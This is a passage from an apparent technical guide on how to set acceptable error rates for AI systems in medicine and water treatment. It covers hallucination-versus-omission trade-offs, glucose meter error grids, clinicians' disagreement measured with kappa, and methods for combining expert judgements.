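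The first premise does not distinguish accepting errors from putting up with them. A hospital may put up with missing instructions only because it has had no affordable way to catch them. If a £5,000 program can now catch them, the doctors' old error rate is a poor reason not to buy it. A defender of the comparator can reply that the hospital should then run the program on the doctors' letters too. This is a good reply, but the doctors' error rate would then fall as well, so the comparator would no longer be fixed.

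The second premise often fails because nobody has said what to count. An error rate of 1 in 100 words puts an average of three errors in a 300-word letter, while a rate of 1 in 100 letters leaves 99 of every 100 letters free of errors. Most hospitals would also have to measure their doctors' error rate first, and the result may surprise them. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) cites error rates of 10 to 14 per cent for people judging from X-rays whether a knee had osteoarthritis. An AI system for the same condition had an error rate of 13 per cent.

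The comparison fails in a different way if the system detects more than people do. The AI Airlock examined Octopath, which reviews tissue slides for cancer and reportedly found 32 per cent more dividing cells than pathologists did. Molecular staining supported a high proportion of its detections. If the pathologists' count is the standard, even the extra cells that Octopath identified correctly are scored as errors. An independent measure such as staining can solve this problem, but no equivalent exists for a discharge letter.

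### One model in every hospital

The first of two objections to the third premise is that a single model can repeat the same mistake everywhere. Suppose 1,000 patients a year, spread across 100 hospitals, take a rare pair of drugs that requires a warning in the letter. Doctors forget the warning 1 time in 100, so about 10 patients go without it. Now suppose all 100 hospitals use one model, which has a 1 in 100 chance of always missing this pair. The average is still 10 patients, but the actual number will be either 0 or 1,000.

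HSE similarly treats one large disaster as a different problem from many small ones, and sets a separate limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people. The figure doesn't apply here, because HSE intended it for single events at major industrial sites.

On the other hand, a developer can correct a shared mistake at every hospital with a single fix, while doctors have to learn from their mistakes individually. Lenskjold and colleagues note that a fixed algorithm doesn't get tired and reads the same X-ray the same way on day 1 and day 100. That should also make a repeated mistake easier to find, but someone has to report it and someone else has to notice that the reports match. Participants at the MHRA workshop heard that many clinicians may not know that Britain's Yellow Card scheme for reporting problems with medicines and devices also covers software.

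The other objection is that people may find a model's errors harder to notice, because language models produce plausible text even when they are wrong. Suppose junior doctors' draft letters have a serious gap 2 times in 100, and the senior doctor who signs them misses 1 gap in 4. In 2,000 letters, 10 go out with a gap. The model's drafts have a serious gap only 1 time in 100, but they read so well that the senior doctor misses 3 in 4. In 2,000 letters, 15 go out with a gap, although the model makes half as many errors.

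There is limited evidence for this concern. TORTUS, which drafts notes from recorded consultations, had a precision score of 0.989 in real use. Participants in an Airlock workshop warned that users may check less carefully as they come to trust such a system, but they had not measured this. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) describes a monitoring trial that covered 180 reports at two hospitals and found a pattern of over-reliance on the AI at one of them. Tiredness, time pressure and distraction contributed.

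Human performance can still serve as the benchmark despite this objection if the hospital compares the errors that remain after a doctor has checked the model's draft with the errors that remain under the old arrangement. Counting the errors that remain after the check requires testing the doctor and the model together.

### Asking more of a machine

Many professionals reject the fourth premise, at least in surveys. After an AI system misclassified its first patient in clinical use at a Copenhagen hospital, Lenskjold and colleagues wondered how many such errors they should accept. In February 2022, they asked staff at a radiology department meeting what error rate would be acceptable in reporting on knee osteoarthritis, first for humans and then for AI. On average, the 44 people in the analysis accepted an error rate of 11.3 per cent from humans but only 6.8 per cent from AI.

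The AI system's error rate of 13 per cent exceeded both limits. But the human readers' error rates, 10 to 14 per cent, also exceeded the limit the staff set for AI.

The survey was informal. It included secretaries and administrators as well as radiologists, and the researchers did not record who gave which answer. Everyone answered the question about humans first, which may have influenced their answer about AI. The researchers excluded one outlier, who accepted 30 per cent from humans and 80 per cent from AI. Including that person would bring the averages to about 11.7 per cent for humans and 8.4 per cent for AI, narrowing the gap from 4.5 percentage points to 3.3. The answers varied so much (the standard deviations were about 9 points) that the department can hardly have had a shared limit for humans or for AI.

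A larger survey points in the same direction. *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence in ophthalmology* (Scheetz, Rothschild and colleagues, 2021) received 632 complete responses from eye specialists, dermatologists, radiologists and radiation oncologists in Australia and New Zealand in 2019. For disease screening, 64 per cent wanted AI to perform better than the average specialist, and 80 per cent wanted the same of systems that help a specialist make a diagnosis. Between 19 and 31 per cent, depending on specialty, wanted these diagnostic systems to perform better than the best specialist.

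One possible reason to demand more of a system when a specialist is there to catch its errors is that specialists gain little from advice no better than their own judgement, whereas an average screening system could still help people who would otherwise get no screening. The survey can't confirm this explanation. Only 5 to 20 per cent of the members of each professional college responded, and 81 per cent of respondents had never used AI in their clinical work. Both surveys concerned medical images, so clinicians might set quite different limits for a drafted letter.

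These results show that people expect more of AI than of humans, but not that they should. Lenskjold et al. suggest that colleagues forgive one another more easily because they have built up goodwill, which would explain the higher standard for AI but not justify it.

HSE's limits provide a better argument, though it doesn't clearly separate machines from people. The limits are ten times stricter for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them than for workers, which is a precedent for considering how someone came to face a risk as well as how large it is. Patients don't usually choose to have a model draft their letter, but they don't choose which junior doctor writes it either.

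Uncertainty is a stronger reason to set a stricter limit for AI. A hospital has years of experience with its doctors' mistakes, whereas a new model may have passed a test on only 200 drafts. It is reasonable to require a safety margin at first, but the margin should shrink as evidence grows. A permanently stricter limit can harm patients. If a system makes errors in 9 per cent of cases and human readers in 11.3 per cent, a department that sets a limit of 6.8 per cent for AI will keep its human readers, who will make 23 more errors in every 1,000 cases than the system would.

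The fourth premise can also fail in the other direction. Lenskjold and colleagues ask whether a department should accept an AI system that is slightly less accurate than people if it frees radiologists for more complicated scans. A standard that requires AI to be at least as accurate as people would rule this out, but one that weighs benefit against risk could allow it.

### Omissions against hallucinations

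The discussion so far treats the error rate as a single number, but a change to a system often replaces one kind of error with another. SmartGuideline, from the company AutoMedica, answers clinicians' questions based on passages it retrieves from official British treatment guidelines and medicines information. It declines to answer if it can't find enough information. As part of the AI Airlock, AutoMedica compared an early version with GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI.

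In 333 answers, SmartGuideline produced 35 omissions and no major hallucinations. In 80 answers, GPT-4o produced 6 major hallucinations and no omissions. A hallucination was major if it could have affected a clinical decision. An omission meant the system said it couldn't answer when the necessary information was there.

Let H be the cost of a major hallucination and O the cost of an omission, in whatever units the clinicians choose. The average cost per answer is then

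SmartGuideline: (35/333) × O ≈ 0.105 × O

GPT-4o: (6/80) × H = 0.075 × H

SmartGuideline is preferable if a major hallucination is more than about 1.4 times as bad as an omission (0.075 × H > 0.105 × O).

The samples are too small to fix that figure precisely. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 3.2. At 0.6, SmartGuideline would be preferable even if an omission were somewhat worse than a hallucination, but at 3.2 it would be preferable only if a hallucination were more than three times as bad as an omission. This range also assumes that the two error rates observed as zero are truly zero. By the approximation used earlier for missed cancers, SmartGuideline's true rate of major hallucinations could be almost 1 in 100, and GPT-4o's true rate of omissions could be almost 4 in 100. MHRA's two reports also give different totals for SmartGuideline's answers. Using the pilot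 report's 413 instead of 333 would lower the break-even figure from 1.4 to 1.1.

Whether a hallucination is 1.4 times as bad as an omission depends on what happens next. Some workshop participants argued that an omission can be just as harmful, especially if the clinician doesn't know something is missing. The pilot report, by contrast, treats SmartGuideline's omissions as having no clinical risk, because the system gave the doctor nothing to act on.

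The difference between visible and silent omissions explains much of this disagreement. A doctor who reads "insufficient information" can look up the guideline in a few minutes, although some may wrongly conclude that no guideline exists. But if a discharge summary omits the instruction to stop a blood thinner, the doctor reading it has no reason to check for one. A hospital could therefore accept SmartGuideline's trade-off for a question-answering tool but reject it for discharge summaries.

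The pilot report's risk scores depend heavily on that judgement. Each is a likelihood score multiplied by a severity score, with the higher score used where the two kinds of error differ. GPT-4o received 3 × 3 = 9, and SmartGuideline received 2 × 1 = 2. If the assessors had given omissions the same severity as hallucinations, SmartGuideline would have received 6.

A later version largely avoided the trade-off. In a test with 436 answers from each system, SmartGuideline had 5 omissions and no hallucinations, while GPT-4o had 3 omissions and 23 hallucinations. SmartGuideline would be preferable unless an omission were more than 11.5 times as bad as a hallucination. This result isn't directly comparable with the earlier one, because the 23 hallucinations included broadly correct answers that cited nonexistent sources. Still, it shows that the parties should ask whether a better design could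 reduce both kinds of error before they negotiate over which to accept.

### Setting a threshold from the costs

Where a trade-off remains, the same reasoning can set a decision threshold. Suppose the chlorine model estimates the probability p that the water is under-treated, and the developer has to decide how high p should be before the alarm sounds. Let M be the cost of missing under-treated water and F the cost of a false alarm. Staying silent has an expected cost of p × M, and sounding the alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. The alarm should therefore sound when

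p × M > (1 − p) × F

or, after rearranging,

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the alarm should sound whenever the probability of under-treated water is above 1 per cent. A threshold of 50 per cent is right only if the two errors are equally bad. A developer who chooses it is in effect treating a failure to detect under-treated water as no worse than waking an operator unnecessarily, which the process engineer would never accept.

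People who find it hard to state such a ratio directly can work it out from a choice between results. In the earlier example, the alarm caught 8 of 10 hours of under-treated water and gave 9 false alarms. Suppose a lower threshold would catch all 10 but give 27 false alarms. The plant would have 2 fewer misses and 18 more false alarms, so the change is worthwhile if a miss is more than 9 times as bad as a false alarm. The engineer and the operator can discuss that choice without knowing how the model works.

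The rule assumes that the model's probabilities are accurate, so that the water is under-treated in about 1 in 10 of the hours to which the model gives a probability of 10 per cent. It also assumes that each false alarm does the same harm. Once alarm fatigue sets in, later false alarms do far more harm than the first, and a very low threshold could make the water less safe. Misses also vary in severity, since a slightly low dose in dry weather is less dangerous than a very low one after a storm. A single value for M can't capture that difference, so the engineer would need to weight errors of different sizes separately, much as clinicians did when they drew error grids for blood glucose meters.

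## Glucose meter error grids and the clinicians who drew them

An error grid is a chart that assigns a level of clinical risk to every combination of a true value and a measured one. Clinicians have drawn such grids for blood glucose meters since 1987, and engineers can use them to test a meter against clinical judgement without asking a clinician about each reading.

People with diabetes test a drop of blood at home with a glucose meter and use the reading to decide whether to eat sugar, inject insulin or do nothing. Very low glucose can cause seizures or death within hours, while high glucose usually causes harm more slowly.

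In *Evaluating clinical accuracy of systems for self-monitoring of blood glucose*, Clarke, Cox and colleagues (1987) objected that most studies of these meters measured accuracy in ways that might not be clinically useful. Their grid took account of the meter's reading, the true value, the relative difference between the two and what that difference would mean for the patient.

### Two errors of 60

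The grid's horizontal axis shows the reference value, usually from a laboratory instrument, and the vertical axis shows the meter's reading. Each test gives one point. A perfect meter's points would all lie on the diagonal, and the engineer counts how many of a real meter's points fall in each zone.

Worth, Dunne and colleagues (2022), in *The hypoglycaemia error grid*, give definitions of the zones in Clarke's grid and in its best-known successor, the Parkes grid. In simplified form, they are:

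| Zone | Clarke grid (1987) | Parkes grid (2000) |
|---|---|---|
| A | Reading within 20 per cent of the true value | No effect on the outcome |
| B | More than 20 per cent off, but no wrong treatment | Different treatment, little or no effect on the outcome |
| C | Unnecessary treatment | Different treatment, probably a different outcome |
| D | A dangerous low or high goes undetected | Possibly a significant medical risk |
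| E | The patient treats a low as a high, or the reverse | Possibly dangerous consequences |

Clarke (2010) explains that his grid assumes patients aim for 70 to 180 milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood (mg/dL) and treat any reading outside that range.

Suppose a meter reads 110 when the true value is 50. The patient needs sugar at once, but 110 is on target, so she does nothing. This error falls in Clarke's zone D. Now suppose the meter reads 290 when the true value is 350. Both numbers are far above the target, so she takes insulin either way. The dose may be a little small, but her next reading will probably show that she needs more. This error is 17 per cent of the true value and falls in zone A.

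Each error is 60 mg/dL, so a developer who reported only the average error would count them equally. Percentages separate these two cases (120 per cent against 17), but errors with different consequences can still have the same percentage. A true 60 read as 75 and a true 120 read as 150 are both 25 per cent too high. The reading of 75 hides low blood glucose and falls in zone D, while the reading of 150 doesn't change what the patient does and falls in zone B.

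### From five authors to 206 clinicians

The Clarke grid had five authors, and critics later complained that too few clinicians had informed it and that some boundaries were in the wrong place. For a true value of 60 mg/dL, a reading of 71 is in zone A (harmless) because it is within 20 per cent, but a reading of 73 is in zone D (dangerous), though few clinicians would say that the extra 2 mg/dL makes the error dangerous.

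Joan Parkes and her colleagues therefore surveyed a larger group, 100 physicians at an American diabetes meeting in June 1994, and published the consensus in 2000. In their grid, risk rises from one zone to the next without such jumps, and the zones depend on what would happen to the patient rather than on a percentage. *The Progress of Glucose Monitoring* notes that they also drew separate grids for type 1 and type 2 diabetes, because people with type 2 can tolerate larger errors.

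Treatment has changed since 1994, when doctors were only beginning to absorb a major trial of tight glucose control and the newer insulins that many patients now use weren't yet on sale. David Klonoff, a diabetes specialist who worked on the next grid, says in Healio's *New error grid better tailored to assess CGM accuracy* (2025) that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also wanted to know how dangerous a recalled meter's readings had been.

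For *The surveillance error grid*, Klonoff, Lias and colleagues (2014) surveyed 206 diabetes clinicians about four patient scenarios, including both types of diabetes and patients with and without insulin. They averaged the clinicians' risk ratings to give each pair of true and measured glucose values a score from 0 (no risk) to 4 (extreme risk). The grid has 581 values on each axis, or 337,561 pairs, so a regulator can see small differences in risk that five broad zones would hide.

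Averaging can hide disagreement. If half the clinicians rate an error 0 and the other half rate it 2, the grid gives it a 1, which none of them chose. The survey found no significant differences between clinicians who treat adults and those who treat children, or between four types of clinician. Clinicians inside and outside the United States differed slightly, but the panel decided that the differences didn't justify two grids. Clinicians within each group could still have disagreed widely, even where the group averages were similar.

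Once the scores existed, engineers could put them directly into a program. *Blood Glucose Prediction with Variance Estimation Using Recurrent Neural Networks* uses them to judge a neural network that forecasts a patient's glucose:

SE = (1/T) × Σ e(y, ŷ)

Here y is the true value, ŷ is the forecast, e(y, ŷ) is the grid's risk score for that pair, and the sum runs over all T forecasts. A network can have a small average error and still score badly if its errors fall in parts of the grid that clinicians consider dangerous.

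But the 2014 grid was awkward for outsiders to use. Worth and colleagues could use it only through a website, and they requested the code but did not receive it. Specialists also had not agreed on a grid for continuous glucose monitors, which measure glucose every few minutes with a sensor under the skin.

In 2024 the Diabetes Technology Society, a US non-profit organisation, tried to repair both defects. *The Diabetes Technology Society Error Grid and Trend Accuracy Matrix*, by Klonoff, Freckmann and colleagues, puts the number of experts involved at 89, though Healio reports 94. The group smoothed the 2014 grid into five zones with straight borders, which anyone can draw, and applied the same zones to meters and continuous monitors. When the group re-plotted data from 18 meters, 2.6 per cent of the readings moved from zone A to zone B and another 2.6 per cent moved the other way, so the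 overall share in zone A stayed the same even though about 1 reading in 20 changed zones.

The group also added a table for trends, because a continuous monitor shows how fast glucose is rising or falling as well as its level. According to Healio, the table rates a large overestimate of a rise as an extreme risk and a large underestimate as only a high one, probably because a patient who sees her glucose climbing fast may take insulin she doesn't need.

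### How the grid entered a standard

ISO 15197:2013, the international standard for home glucose meters, contains two accuracy requirements:

- At least 95 per cent of readings must be within 15 mg/dL of the reference value if it is below 100 mg/dL, or within 15 per cent if it is 100 or above.
- At least 99 per cent of readings must fall in zones A and B of the Parkes grid for type 1 diabetes.

Suppose a manufacturer tests a meter 1,000 times. In 960 tests the reading is almost perfect, and in the other 40 it is 110 when the true value is 50. The meter meets the numerical limits, which allow 50 readings to be wrong by any amount, but fails the grid requirement, which allows only 10 readings outside zones A and B. The reading of 290 for a true 350 misses the 15 per cent limit but stays within the permitted zones.

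The numerical limits therefore detect meters that are often somewhat inaccurate, and the grid detects meters that make rare but dangerous errors. Engineers can run both checks even if they don't know how to treat diabetes, and clinicians need not know how the sensor works to discuss the zones. Sociologists would call the grid a boundary object, which is something several groups use while each understands it in its own way.

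The numerical limits on meter error also affect patients' insulin doses. Slides by Thorpe cite a 2010 estimate by Karon and colleagues that 6.1 per cent of doses would be moderately wrong if meters could be off by 20 per cent, the limit in the 2003 edition of the standard. The estimate falls to 2.0 per cent of doses with a 15 per cent limit and 0.2 per cent with a 10 per cent limit.

*The surveillance error grid* acknowledges that regulators had not widely used error grids to decide which meters to allow on the market, and suggests using the new grid to monitor meters already on sale.

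Researchers can also read too much into a good result. *Clinical performance evaluation of the SiJoy GS1 continuous glucose monitor* reports that 89 per cent of readings fell in zone A and the rest in zone B, and concludes from this that the sensor fully meets ISO 15197:2013 and is safe for daily use. But the zones are only one of the standard's two accuracy requirements. The participants were also healthy adults, whose glucose seldom reaches the levels at which a wrong reading is most dangerous.

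### Eighteen meters from the shops

A meter that meets the specification in the manufacturer's tests may do worse after it goes on sale. Klonoff, Parkes and colleagues (2018), in *Investigation of the Accuracy of 18 Marketed Blood Glucose Monitors*, tested 18 FDA-cleared models, which made up about 90 per cent of those in commercial use from 2013 to 2015. They bought the meters from ordinary outlets. Trained staff at three sites used them on blood from 1,035 people.

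Each model went through three studies of about 100 readings. To pass a study of 100, it needed at least 91 readings within limits like those in ISO 15197:2013. Only 6 of the 18 models passed all three. A meter that truly kept 95 per cent of its readings within the limits would pass all three about 92 times in 100, so bad luck would probably account for only one or two of the 12 failures.

Abbott, which makes glucose meters, paid for the work. The researchers hid the brands from investigators, laboratory staff, the statistician and the sponsor until they had posted the results. One of Abbott's two models passed, and the other failed one study.

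The programme also scored every reading on the 2014 grid, but the score did not affect whether a meter passed. According to the results that Klonoff, Parkes and colleagues posted, the share of readings with no clinical risk ranged from 87.5 to 99.7 per cent. Across all the meters, 598 of 5,584 readings broke the numerical limits, but only 286 carried any risk on the grid. More than half of the readings that counted against a meter were therefore harmless in the clinicians' judgement.

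The meters also rank differently on the two measures. The Gmate Smart had the most readings outside the limits, 94 out of 320, but the Advocate Redi-Code+ had the lowest share of readings without risk.

The failure rate also depends partly on the choice of limit. With limits of 20 mg/dL and 20 per cent, 14 of the 18 models would have kept about 95 per cent or more of their readings inside, while the other four would still have fallen short. Patients at home may also get worse results than trained staff.

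### Patients the grids leave out

An error grid drawn for one group of patients can misstate the risk of a meter error in another group. Children with congenital hyperinsulinism produce too much insulin, so their glucose can fall dangerously low without symptoms. Their doctors worry about missed lows but very little about missed highs, which matter greatly to someone who takes insulin for diabetes.

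Worth and colleagues surveyed all 14 consultants who regularly treated the condition at Britain's two specialist centres, and all replied. Each consultant divided the glucose scale into ranges and rated the risk of various mismatches from A (none) to D (severe). The researchers applied the answers to a grid of 10,000 combinations, averaged the 14 ratings in each cell and straightened the jagged borders. The experts then approved the straightened borders.

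They tried the new grid on ten children who wore a continuous monitor for up to 12 weeks and also did fingerprick tests. In 1,441 paired readings, the monitor missed 104 of the 185 lows. The Clarke grid placed 53 of those missed lows in its no-risk zone, the Parkes grid placed 84 there, and the new grid placed none there. The new grid was still more lenient overall. It placed 88 per cent of all readings in zone A, compared with 63 per cent for the Clarke grid and 77 per cent for the Parkes grid.

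The choice of readings affected the results almost as much as the choice of grid. On the new grid, 4.7 per cent of all pairs carried a moderate risk, compared with 15.2 per cent of pairs in which at least one value was below 4 millimoles per litre (72 mg/dL). The larger figure is more relevant to a parent who uses the monitor to catch low glucose.

This evidence comes from ten children and doctors at two centres in one country. The fingerprick meter that served as the reference also makes errors, so some apparent misses may not have been real. The comparison between grids is still valid because all of them were applied to the same readings.

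Bond, Asma and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluation of commercial point-of-care glucometers for detection and monitoring of neonatal hypoglycemia* that newborns have no error grid of their own. The clinically important range for newborns is roughly 25 to 79 mg/dL, most of which is below the low-glucose treatment threshold used in Clarke's grid. Red blood cells also make up a larger share of a healthy newborn's blood than of an adult's, and a much smaller share in some sick babies, which can distort readings from meters designed for adults.

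The numerical limits fit newborns poorly too. A reading of 55 mg/dL for a true value of 40 is within 15 mg/dL and would pass, although it is 38 per cent too high. Bond and colleagues tested 11 meters on adult blood altered to resemble a newborn's, and plotted the results on the Parkes grid because they had no better one. They warn that the grid may not correctly reflect the accuracy newborns need.

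### What a language model lacks

The grid works partly because a meter produces a single number, so clinicians can rate every possible error in advance. They couldn't do this for a discharge summary, which can go wrong in too many ways to list.

Meters also have a reference method. If a manufacturer disputes a reading, a laboratory can check it with an instrument that is accurate to within a small margin. For a discharge summary, clinicians can only write a rubric listing the points a good summary should contain, and two clinicians may list different points.

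Knowing the treatments in advance matters just as much. A patient who reads her meter has only a few choices, so Clarke's grid could assume which one she would make. A family doctor who reads a summary might change a prescription, order a test, telephone the hospital or overlook the error, so a grid for summaries could not assume a single response.

The chlorine model is much closer to a glucose meter. The process engineer could plot the dose the water needed, according to laboratory tests, against the dose the model recommended, and mark a zone where microbes would survive. She would need a different grid for days when the utility drains half the contact tank, just as doctors needed one for children with hyperinsulinism.

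A hospital could use the same method for the numbers in a discharge summary. It could plot the dose in each draft against the dose on the patient's chart, with a separate grid for each medicine, because doubling a vitamin is less serious than doubling a blood thinner. This would catch a wrong dose, but not the missing instruction to stop the blood thinner, because an instruction that isn't in the draft has no number to plot.

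## When domain experts disagree with one another

If a contract says "a clinician" decides whether an omission is serious, the result may depend on which clinician the hospital asks. A water utility has the same problem with its process engineers. The parties should find out how closely the experts agree before they write any one expert's judgement into a specification.

### Agreement beyond chance

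Suppose two clinicians, Amin and Bell, read the same 100 draft summaries and mark each one as safe or unsafe to send.

| | Bell: safe | Bell: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amin: safe | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Amin: unsafe | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The two experts agree on 90 of the 100 drafts, but they would agree on about 82 by chance. If each picked 10 drafts at random to call unsafe, both would call about 81 drafts safe (0.9 × 0.9) and about 1 unsafe (0.1 × 0.1).

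Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, removes that luck. With p₀ for the observed agreement and pₑ for the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa is a better guide here than the 90 per cent figure because the clinicians agreed on only 5 of the 15 drafts that at least one of them called unsafe. A developer who fixed every draft that Amin rejected would still send out five that Bell thinks are dangerous.

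Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. If the clinicians again agreed on 90 of the 100 drafts, but each rated 50 unsafe, kappa would be 0.8. A contract that sets a minimum kappa therefore has to specify which drafts the clinicians will rate. Raters with a high kappa can still be wrong, since two clinicians who trained at the same hospital may make the same mistake.

### Physicians who write the criteria

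Developers of language models already rely on clinicians' judgements on a large scale. For *HealthBench* (2025), Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI had 262 physicians write 48,562 different criteria for judging a model's replies in 5,000 health conversations. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. For example, one might award points for telling a user with chest pain to call an ambulance.

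A language model, GPT-4.1, then checks each reply against the criteria. Its grades matched physicians' grades about as well as physicians' grades matched one another. That is a reasonable case for using it in place of a physician, but it also means it inherits whatever uncertainty the physicians had.

OpenAI's o3 model scored 60 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for the older GPT-4o. On a harder subset, o3 scored 32 per cent, and OpenAI reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 scored 46 per cent.

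Most of the benchmark's criteria each apply to a single conversation. A smaller version uses only 34 criteria, which physicians validated by consensus. A hospital that adopted those would have firmer support for each one, but it would lose the questions on which physicians differ, which are probably the ones its own staff will argue about. The scoring is also weak for safety purposes because points add up, so a reply that loses 8 points for dangerous advice can earn them back through clarity and completeness.

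*First, Do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Experts rated 4,249 possible actions in those cases, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Each action received three ratings, 12,747 in all, so the data can show where raters disagreed. Across 31 language models, severe harm occurred in up to 22.2 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Omissions accounted for 76.6 per cent of the errors, so a specification that covered only harmful recommendations would have missed about three-quarters of them. The best models still did better on safety than generalist physicians.

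The CREOLA scheme is closer to the discharge-summary model, because it concerns notes that a language model writes from a consultation. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had clinicians check 12,999 sentences. The clinicians found 191 hallucinations (1.47 per cent) and classed 84 of them as major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. They also found that the notes omitted 3.45 per cent of transcript sentences, but classed only about one in six of these omissions as major.

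In a contract, disagreement would matter most over whether a hallucination is major or minor. With 84 major hallucinations, the rate is 0.65 per cent of sentences. If a more lenient group of clinicians reclassified 17 of them as minor, the rate would fall to 0.52 per cent, and a model that had failed a limit of 0.6 per cent would pass with the same output.

### When the reference standard is in doubt

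Laboratory results can't always settle disagreements between experts, because laboratories can be wrong too. Panakeia's PANProfiler Colorectal predicts from images of bowel cancer tissue whether the tumour has lost its ability to repair certain DNA errors. Doctors use this information to choose a treatment and usually get it from a separate laboratory test.

MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), which collects the developers' own accounts, describes a test on 2,636 images from 791 patients in Leeds. The person who ran the software did not know the laboratory results. The software gave a definite answer for 80 per cent of the images and called the rest indeterminate. Panakeia published percentages, and the following counts reproduce them:

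| | Laboratory: repair faulty | Laboratory: repair intact |
|---|---|---|
| Software: repair faulty | 274 | 113 |
| Software: repair intact | 6 | 1,716 |

If the laboratory is always right, the software's sensitivity is 274/280, or 97.9 per cent, and its specificity is 1,716/1,829, or 93.8 per cent. If the laboratory may be wrong, statisticians call the same two fractions positive and negative percent agreement. The numbers are identical, but the 119 mismatches change their meaning. On the accuracy reading, the software made 119 errors. On the agreement reading, the software and the laboratory differed 119 times, and either could have been at fault. (Kappa for this table is about 0.79.)

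Panakeia has a reason to prefer the second reading, but its argument has some merit. The company notes in DigitalHealth.London's *Panakeia joins digital health companies shaping the future of AIaMD regulation* that laboratory results can vary with the method and the laboratory. If a laboratory gets 5 tumours in 100 wrong, a perfect program would disagree with it five times and score 95 per cent, while a program that copied all of the laboratory's mistakes would score 100 per cent. The MHRA accepts that agreement measures may be more appropriate when the comparator is imperfect.

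Describing results as "agreement" can let a developer stop investigating. If 113 false alarms are relabelled as differences of opinion, nobody has to explain them. A specification could instead require another test on every mismatch. It should also require that test on a random sample of the matches, because retesting only the mismatches can only improve the software's score and would never reveal the tumours that both the software and the laboratory got wrong.

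Participants at a workshop in February 2026 agreed that developers should still report sensitivity and specificity, and could add agreement measures if they justified doing so. But MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* records some tension over whether manufacturers or regulators should choose the measures. One clinician at the workshop wanted accurate results from a few trusted measures rather than a long list.

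Octopath found 32 per cent more dividing cells than pathologists did, and a stain for pHH3, a molecular marker of cell division, supported many of its detections. This casts doubt on the experts' judgement. The University College London team that took Octopath through the AI Airlock proposed a "Hierarchy of Truth", in which biological evidence could outweigh a consensus of pathologists.

As a hypothetical example, suppose pathologists mark 100 cells and Octopath marks the same 100 plus 32 more. Judged against the pathologists, 24 per cent of Octopath's detections are false. If the stain confirms the shared 100 and 24 of the other 32, only 6 per cent of Octopath's detections are false, and the pathologists have missed 24 of the 124 confirmed cells, or 19 per cent.

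MHRA explains that the stain also marks cells in the stage just before division, so a pathologist could reasonably decline to count some of them. A fuller count also may not lead to better treatment. Suppose a guideline assigns a tumour to a higher grade if it has 10 or more dividing cells in a given area, a cut-off based on pathologists' counts. A tumour in which a pathologist counts 8 would have between 10 and 11 by Octopath's count, so it would move up a grade even though the tumour hadn't changed. The guideline would need a new cut-off based on patient outcomes.

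Workshop participants also discussed using two-year survival as evidence, which addresses this problem but takes two years to collect. In the meantime, they were willing to accept agreement with pathologists as a benchmark if the developer justified it. The Octopath figures were used to start a discussion and did not come from a formal trial, so they are weak evidence that software outperforms pathologists.

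### Four ways to combine judgements

To rate how serious an omission in a discharge summary is, a hospital has to combine the opinions of its clinicians.

Suppose a draft fails to mention that surgeons removed the patient's spleen after a car accident. Ten clinicians rate the omission on a scale from 1 (no effect) to 5 (death). Seven rate it 2, because they expect the family doctor to learn about the operation some other way. The other three often treat severe infections. They know that a person without a spleen can die of an ordinary bacterial infection within a day or two, so they rate the omission 5. All ten rate another error, a wrong date for a routine blood test, as 3.

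| Error | Ratings | Mean | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing spleen removal | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5 | 2.9 | 2 | 5 |
| Wrong date for blood test | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3 | 3 |

A hospital that corrects only errors with a mean rating of 3 or more will correct the date error but not the spleen error. The spleen error's mean of 2.9 looks like a mild consensus, although no clinician rated it 3 and three expect it to cause a death. An averaged glucose error grid can hide the same kind of split, and the median hides it even more. Using the highest rating would protect this patient, but then one very cautious clinician could make every error count as fatal.

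The clinicians may agree about the patient but have rated different outcomes, the seven the most likely one and the three the worst plausible one. The hospital could check by asking each of them how likely a death is. If the seven say 1 in 10,000 and the three say 1 in 50, the disagreement is real, and averaging doesn't resolve it, because two reasonable averages differ about twelvefold. The ordinary mean of the ten probabilities is about 1 in 165, while the geometric mean (the tenth root of their product) is about 1 in 2,000.

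The Delphi method gives experts a chance to learn from each other first. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed it in the 1950s. Each expert gives an estimate anonymously, a coordinator sends everyone a summary of the answers, and the experts revise their estimates over two or more rounds. Anonymity makes it easier for a junior doctor to contradict a professor. In the spleen case, the result depends largely on whether the summary includes the experts' reasons. If the three can explain how fast these infections kill, some of the seven will probably revise their estimates upwards. If the coordinator sends only the group's average, the three may drift towards it because they are outnumbered, producing a consensus based on no new information.

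Roger Cooke, a mathematician, proposed giving more weight to experts who have shown that they know how uncertain they are. In his method, set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), experts first answer test questions whose answers the organiser already knows. A hospital might ask how many patients without a spleen it admitted with a severe infection last year. Each expert gives three estimates, which they think the true value has a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance of falling below.

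Over 20 questions, the true values for a well-calibrated expert should fall about once below the low estimate, nine times between low and middle, nine times between middle and high, and once above the high estimate. The method measures the departure from this pattern with

D = 2N × Σ sᵢ × ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

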